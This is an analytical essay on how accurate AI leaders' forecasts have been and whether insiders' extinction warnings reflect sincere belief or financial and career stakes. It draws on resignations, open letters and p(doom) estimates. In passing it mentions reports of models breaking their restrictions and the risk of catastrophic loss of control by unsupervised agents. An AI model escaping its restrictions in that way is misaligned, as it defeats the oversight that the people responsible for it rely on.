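Mayland chose 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, so he or she would get a poor score of 0.96 for reading the rules carefully. Todd calls the 7% estimate for December 2027 "woefully off", but if it was an answer to the panel's question, it will score very well. Some of the experts' low figures for 2030 may also reflect the prize rules rather than doubts about AI. The 20% is therefore weaker evidence of underestimation than it first appears.

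The researchers' median of 2054 is better evidence, and so is a June 2025 remark by the Clay institute's president that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. In June 2026, three months before the proof, 17 forecasters on the public forecasting site Metaculus still had a median date of December 2035 for the question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). They were predicting a stricter event, in which AI works independently and a journal publishes the result, but waiting for publication would not usually add nine years.

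Hassabis came closest on the date. In January 2025, he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". The press later identified it as Navier–Stokes. The proof came about 20 months after his remark, about two months after the July 2026 deadline it implied. The surveyed researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years, roughly 17 times too long. Amodei's forecast of AI with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or 2027 might also imply an early solution, but the Forecasting Research Institute found its implications for these problems unclear.

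Mayland says the question became partly about whether Hassabis was "a serious person", and that this influenced the forecast most. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. Forecasters who disregarded Hassabis's remark because he had something to sell were further from the actual outcome.

But Hassabis was wrong about the project that DeepMind knew from the inside. On 26 August 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that Javier Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician who had teamed up with DeepMind, had found blow-ups in related equations and was still looking for one in Navier–Stokes. Less than two weeks later, a rival company announced that it had found one. Outsiders had been right to doubt that DeepMind would succeed in time. In December 2025, traders on the play-money market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* put the chance at only 22%. If Hassabis's accuracy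 had come from private knowledge, we would expect his forecast to be more accurate about DeepMind than about AI in general. It was less accurate, although a single case is weak evidence.

### Being right for either reason

On the questions that have since resolved, relying on surveys of outside experts and superforecasters would have worked less well than relying on company leaders. A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, had recommended those surveys, which gave much later dates. The reader argued that leaders' incentives outweigh their intelligence and that their statements are a weak data point. The recommendation was a sensible response to those incentives, even though it would have led to worse predictions on these questions.

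The leaders' relative success doesn't show that they are unbiased. They have a financial incentive to say that powerful AI is near, and they see new models before anyone else. When progress is fast, the incentive and the early access lead to the same forecast.

Suppose a biased leader says "soon" 95% of the time, whatever the company's private results show. An informed leader says "soon" 90% of the time when fast progress is coming and 20% of the time when it isn't. An observer starts out thinking the leader is equally likely to be either kind. If the leader says "soon" and progress is fast, the chance that the leader is biased barely changes, rising from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If the leader says "soon" and progress is slow, the chance rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. If the leader says "later" and progress is slow, it falls to 6%.

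The numbers in the example are invented, and a real leader can be both biased and informed. But the example shows why the past 18 months are a poor test. Progress was fast, so people who predicted it were right whatever their motive. Yudkowsky, who wants AI companies to stop, won the olympiad bet, and short timelines help his reputation as surely as they raise the value of Amodei's shares.

Earlier decades were a better test of such predictions. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both were wrong, though they knew the technology as well as anyone alive. Neither had shares worth billions, so enthusiasm or a career spent on one idea was apparently enough to lead them astray. If progress had been slow after 2024,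 more predictions would have failed like these, and the superforecasters' habit of predicting little change would have looked wise, as it did for hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 tournament.

Some of the leaders' forecasts concerned things that moved slowly. Keenable recalls predictions that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, set a goal of one billion AI agents by the end of that year, and later assessments found far fewer. Several of the misses, including Amodei's on code and Altman's on agents, were about how widely people would use AI. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. A leader who sees the next model in the laboratory learns how fast those abilities are growing, but knows little more than anyone else about how fast customers will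 change their habits. Leaders also have the strongest reason to exaggerate adoption, because revenue comes from customers. Ignorance and bias would therefore explain even this pattern about equally well.

Leaders can also make some of their forecasts come true. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff where Hassabis applies AI to drug discovery, hoped to begin clinical trials of its cancer drugs by the end of 2026. The forecast is precise and can soon be checked, but the company's decisions affect the outcome. A leader who predicts that AI will solve a famous problem can have similar influence if he can set thousands of agents to work on it. When such a forecast comes true, it shows that the company had the means and the will to fulfill it, but not necessarily that its leader judges evidence well.

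To separate the effects of private knowledge from those of a financial or career stake, researchers would need leaders' probabilities for many events with set deadlines, including events at rival companies and in fields where progress may stall. Private knowledge should improve leaders' predictions most for their own products, while a stake should make them too optimistic even about things they have no private knowledge of.

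### From capabilities to catastrophe

Even if leaders were nearly right about what AI can do, the 2022 tournament gives little reason to trust their views on whether it will kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link there between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. The two subjects also require different knowledge. A company's test results can show that its next model will be better at mathematics, but they can't show how governments will respond to an accident or whether safety methods that work today will work on much stronger systems.

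The leaders' accuracy about the speed of AI progress is relevant to part of the question. The panel's experts see much more danger in rapid progress than in slow progress. Someone who agrees with them, and who now thinks rapid progress is more likely because the leaders' forecasts have held up, should also raise their estimate of catastrophe, even if the leader who persuaded them insists that AI is safe. The leaders' record on speed doesn't support their reassurances or warnings about safety.

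None of the predictions in the first table is about an accident or an attack. Amodei's prediction about unemployment comes closest to a forecast of harm, and its deadline is 2030. Leaders could start a relevant record now by publishing probabilities for smaller disasters, such as an AI-caused event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage within two years. The panel already forecasts events of that size over longer periods, and a leader's stake in the company would give them a clear reason to guess low.

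## Insiders who warn, resign or gain shares

Company leaders have made few dated forecasts of harm, but many insiders have warned of it in general terms, and some have hurt their own interests by doing so. These cases show a person's stake alongside their statement. They are good evidence that some insiders sincerely fear AI, but much weaker evidence about whether stakes shape estimates of the danger, because hardly anyone has given comparable estimates before and after their stake changed.

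### What it cost to speak

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, and said he did so to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He probably gave up little money. He was 75, and Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) points out that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years, presumably long enough for their stock to vest. He risked some damage to his reputation by warning about methods he had spent his life developing, though the warning also made him far better known.

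Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, risked losing about $1.7 million in equity, most of his wealth, when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused. After the press revealed the terms, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity, but he had expected to lose it when he refused.

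In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies not to use such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let staff take those concerns to regulators and the public. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing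 up Anthropic's valuation".

He still owns equity in OpenAI, so if talk of extinction makes investors keener on AI in general, he could profit from his own warning. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic, which is hard to explain if he wanted to raise its value. If his Anthropic equity vested evenly over four years, as many grants do, he would have secured an eighth of it by staying two more months. Someone who cared mainly about money could have waited until then to post the same warning.

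A sacrifice of this kind shows a person wanted to leave or speak more than they wanted the money. It doesn't show how high they think the risk is, since someone who puts it at 5% might quit for the same reason as someone who puts it at 50%. People also leave for several reasons. Axios' *AI+* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who left in February partly to write poetry. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, which would reward anyone who wants influence, but he could hardly have counted on that. According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had given a very similar warning at least four times since 2023.

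### How much a warning reveals

An invented example shows why it matters how much insiders lose by speaking out. Suppose 30% of insiders privately think the risk is high, and 20% of them say so, which is 6% of all insiders. Suppose also that 2% of the others give the same warning without believing it, perhaps to get attention or impress investors, which is another 1.4% of all insiders. The chance that a speaker is sincere is then 6/(6 + 1.4), or 81%. If the others had less to lose and 10% of them gave the warning, they would add 7% instead, and the chance would fall to 6/(6 + 7), or 46%.

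The result depends on how many people would give a warning they didn't believe. Few would give up equity to do so, which makes Coxon's and Kokotajlo's warnings at least as likely to be sincere as those in the 2% version of the example. But the worried 30% could all be sincere and still be wrong, and their own stakes could have helped mislead them.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July 2026, is closer to the 10% version. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 a day after publication. He also cited an earlier count of signatories at each employer, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn.

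| Employer | Signatories | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it, so an Anthropic employee risked very little by signing and may have felt some pressure to. Signatories also committed themselves to little. They wanted the means to slow development if that became necessary, not an immediate slowdown, and the text doesn't mention extinction. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise because people with different views of the danger could sign. Soares complained that the letter played down the danger. The low risk and the weak commitment each make a signature poor evidence of the signatory's p(doom).

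The anonymous signatures may be more informative. A copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. These signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, apparently saw some drawback to giving their names, and they could not expect public credit for signing.

### What Amodei's 25% refers to

The best-known estimate from a company leader is Amodei's 25%, but reports differ on what it means. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". The quoted answer doesn't mention a date or extinction. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute, citing the Axios article, describes the figure as a 25% chance of human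 extinction within the next few decades. Axios may have encouraged this reading by explaining p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

Amodei might also have been thinking of outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which could be terrible without killing most people. This affects how far he seems to be from other experts. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The odds ratio between Amodei's estimate and that median is 6.3 if his full 25% refers to disasters of that size by 2100, but 2.1 if only 10 percentage points of it do.

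Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, was clearer when he replied to Coxon's post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and reports that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The panel's median expert gave 2% for a less extreme event with a deadline 14 years later. Differences in wording can't explain why Hubinger's estimate is more than five times as high, because they should have made it lower.

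Other insiders and former insiders give figures in the same range. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton at 10% to 20% and Musk at up to 20%. Their estimates overlap, although Musk runs an AI company and Hinton no longer works for one.

### Warnings as advertising

In the business press, Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction work as marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes the same argument from the left and adds that insiders who give such warnings imply that their own work deserves unprecedented investment.

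These critics could be right about the effect of a warning but wrong about the motive. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) recounts a September 2026 debate on this among editors at the news site TechCrunch. One of them, Kirsten Korosec, argued that stories of models breaking their restrictions work as a show of strength, because nobody worries about losing control of a weak model. But she also thought that many of the researchers and executives were probably sincere. A frightening warning might attract investors whether or not the speaker believes it, so its commercial value doesn't show whether the speaker is sincere. That value may help explain why companies let their staff give such warnings in public.

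The warnings have also caused problems for the companies. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* says Hubinger's statement could complicate Anthropic's share offering. Curi reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) that by October politicians had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. Coxon also claimed that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. If that is true, their public statements understate their fear, which is the opposite of what the advertising explanation predicts.

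Staff doubts that became public in November are also difficult to explain as advertising. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models. Several complained that executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Saying that a model is too powerful to release might help a company's marketing, but reports that staff distrust its executives would not.

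A company's actions can be better evidence than its statements. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei confirmed parts of Mills's account and said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. A delay in a competitive market costs money, so it is harder to dismiss as publicity than a statement is. But outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't easily judge how much the company gave up.

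### Rules that might hurt rivals

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects a different commercial motive. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate.

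Sacks's argument rests on fixed costs. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but all of it from a startup that earns $10 million. Sacks applied this argument to the plan Amodei published in November 2026, which includes independent audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies. According to VandeHei and Allen, he said large labs could absorb such costs but the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

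Amodei had answered the general charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". One part of the November plan fits that description. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models. The audits fit Sacks's description better, unless the law exempts small developers.

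People can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them, so even rules that favoured Anthropic would not show that its staff are pretending to be afraid. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that Sacks himself thought Anthropic might have had ideological reasons rather than a wish to shut out competitors. However, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested in September that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". That suggestion is hard to reconcile with Coxon's giving up equity or criticising Anthropic.

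Sacks also asked why companies that want to slow down need the government's permission, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). The question is reasonable, since one might expect a company that truly anticipated disaster to stop. One answer, given in the July letter, is that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company can believe in the danger and keep building if it thinks a less careful rival would take its place. This argument is also very convenient for people who would get rich by continuing, and it would be hard to disprove. Continuing to build is therefore weak evidence about what anyone believes.

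The computer scientist Cal Newport, who has no formal ties to Silicon Valley, thinks money explains little of this behaviour. He argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the dangerous systems are a narrow class of AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of expected revenue, and guesses that they continue because their leaders believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. If so, the warnings are sincere, but people who see themselves as central to the world's fate have a reason other than money to overestimate what they are building.

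### Careers that depend on the danger

Hubinger's equity could push his estimate either way, and his career in safety research gives him a reason to think the danger is real. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, also leads a safety team.

A safety researcher at an AI company may have reasons to avoid very high risk estimates as well as very low ones. If the risk is close to zero, the job is pointless, and if disaster is nearly certain, it is hard to justify helping the company. An estimate in between makes the work necessary and worthwhile. Hubinger's "above 10%", taken with his remark that Anthropic is trying its best, falls in that range. But someone who had weighed the evidence impartially and found it inconclusive would also give an estimate in that range.

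Warnings from people in other jobs don't have this problem. Coxon researched how to train models, and Hinton invented some of the methods. The signatories of the July letter included engineers who train models, several salespeople and a recruiter, although signing required little sacrifice from them.

People with careers in AI safety don't always support the companies that publicise AI's dangers. On the eve of Anthropic's share listing, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, signed a statement attacking the company's reputation for safety. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisation has a reason to stress the danger, but no reason to help Anthropic sell shares.

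Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own more equity, so if he is right, concern at AI companies rises with the financial stake. That would contradict Yampolskiy's expectation that developers will play the danger down. The pattern would fit the advertising explanation, but it would also appear if senior staff saw more worrying test results, or if the people who joined early were already the most worried. Marks was giving his personal impression, and no survey has published figures that would test it.

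### Do estimates move when stakes do?

The most direct test would compare the same person's estimates before and after their financial or career stake changed. Researchers do not appear to have done this systematically for AI insiders. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* records estimates at only one point in time and mixes different definitions of doom. The remaining evidence is individual cases, and the order of events makes most of them hard to interpret.

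While still at Google, Hinton stopped believing that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, about six weeks before he resigned. Both were worried before they gave up their jobs, so their warnings aren't evidence that leaving frees people to see the danger. Coxon's language became much stronger after July, but the letter's wording was a compromise meant to attract as many signatures as possible. It would be more useful to question people who left for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's new job.

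Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026, the same week Coxon resigned. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon. His new position didn't make him sound reassuring, but he had held it for only a day or so, and laboratory studies suggest that biased memories build up over weeks. Someone who joins a safety committee also has a reason to stress the danger.

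Amodei's estimate has changed little while his wealth has grown. Axios noted in September 2025 that he had previously given 25%, and reporters still cited a range of 10% to 25% in 2026, when his company was heading for a valuation in the trillions of dollars. This agrees with the laboratory finding that a larger stake adds little bias. It isn't strong evidence, though, because a leader who has given a number in public has a reason to repeat it, and if he hasn't defined what the number refers to, he can keep it even after his views change substantially.

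### The share listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 changed the stakes of thousands of people. It set a public price for their shares and gave them a market in which they could eventually sell, though it didn't give them more shares. Employees who keep their shares can see the value change each day, but selling leaves them with less to gain from the company's success.

Mills reports that when the company went public, Amodei repeated his concern about the speed of development. Her article about staff doubts appeared within a week of the listing, although some of the conversations behind it probably took place earlier. On 30 November, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block the training or release of dangerous models. Owning publicly traded shares had not visibly made insiders play down the danger in the first two weeks. But none of these statements included a new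 probability, and the insiders had already held valuable equity for years.

OpenAI's planned listing would allow a better test. Nolan reported in September that it had slipped towards 2027. Researchers could ask staff at OpenAI and Anthropic the same dated questions twice, once now and once after OpenAI lists. If the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell by three percentage points at OpenAI and by one at Anthropic, news that reached both companies could explain one point of OpenAI's fall, and the listing might explain the other two. Staff would have to answer anonymously.

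### Why silence is hard to read

Most insiders have said nothing in public about catastrophe, and their silence is much weaker evidence of what they believe than a warning given at personal risk. In the invented example with 2% insincere speakers, the silent group consists of 24% of all insiders who are worried and 68.6% who are unworried. Worried people therefore make up 26% of the silent group, compared with 30% of all insiders. If speaking became more dangerous and only 5% of worried insiders spoke out, worried people would make up 29% of the silent group.

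An employee may say nothing because they aren't worried, because they hope to influence the company from inside, or because they fear losing their job or frightening their family. Before OpenAI changed its exit terms, a former employee's silence could also have been a condition of keeping their equity.

News coverage is biased in the other direction. People who decide that the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it, and a post saying that AI is probably fine is unlikely to reach 100 million people. Reporters also hear mainly from people who want to talk. Mills's two dozen sources would be about 0.15% of the roughly 16,000 people at Anthropic and OpenAI even if they all worked there, and some did not. They can establish that serious doubts exist inside the companies, but not how common those doubts are.

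Counting the people who didn't sign the July letter is no more reliable. About 90% of Anthropic's staff were not on the list when the count was made, within a day or so of publication. Some may not have seen the letter yet, others may have thought AI posed little danger, and anyone who shared Soares's view could have refused because the wording was too weak.
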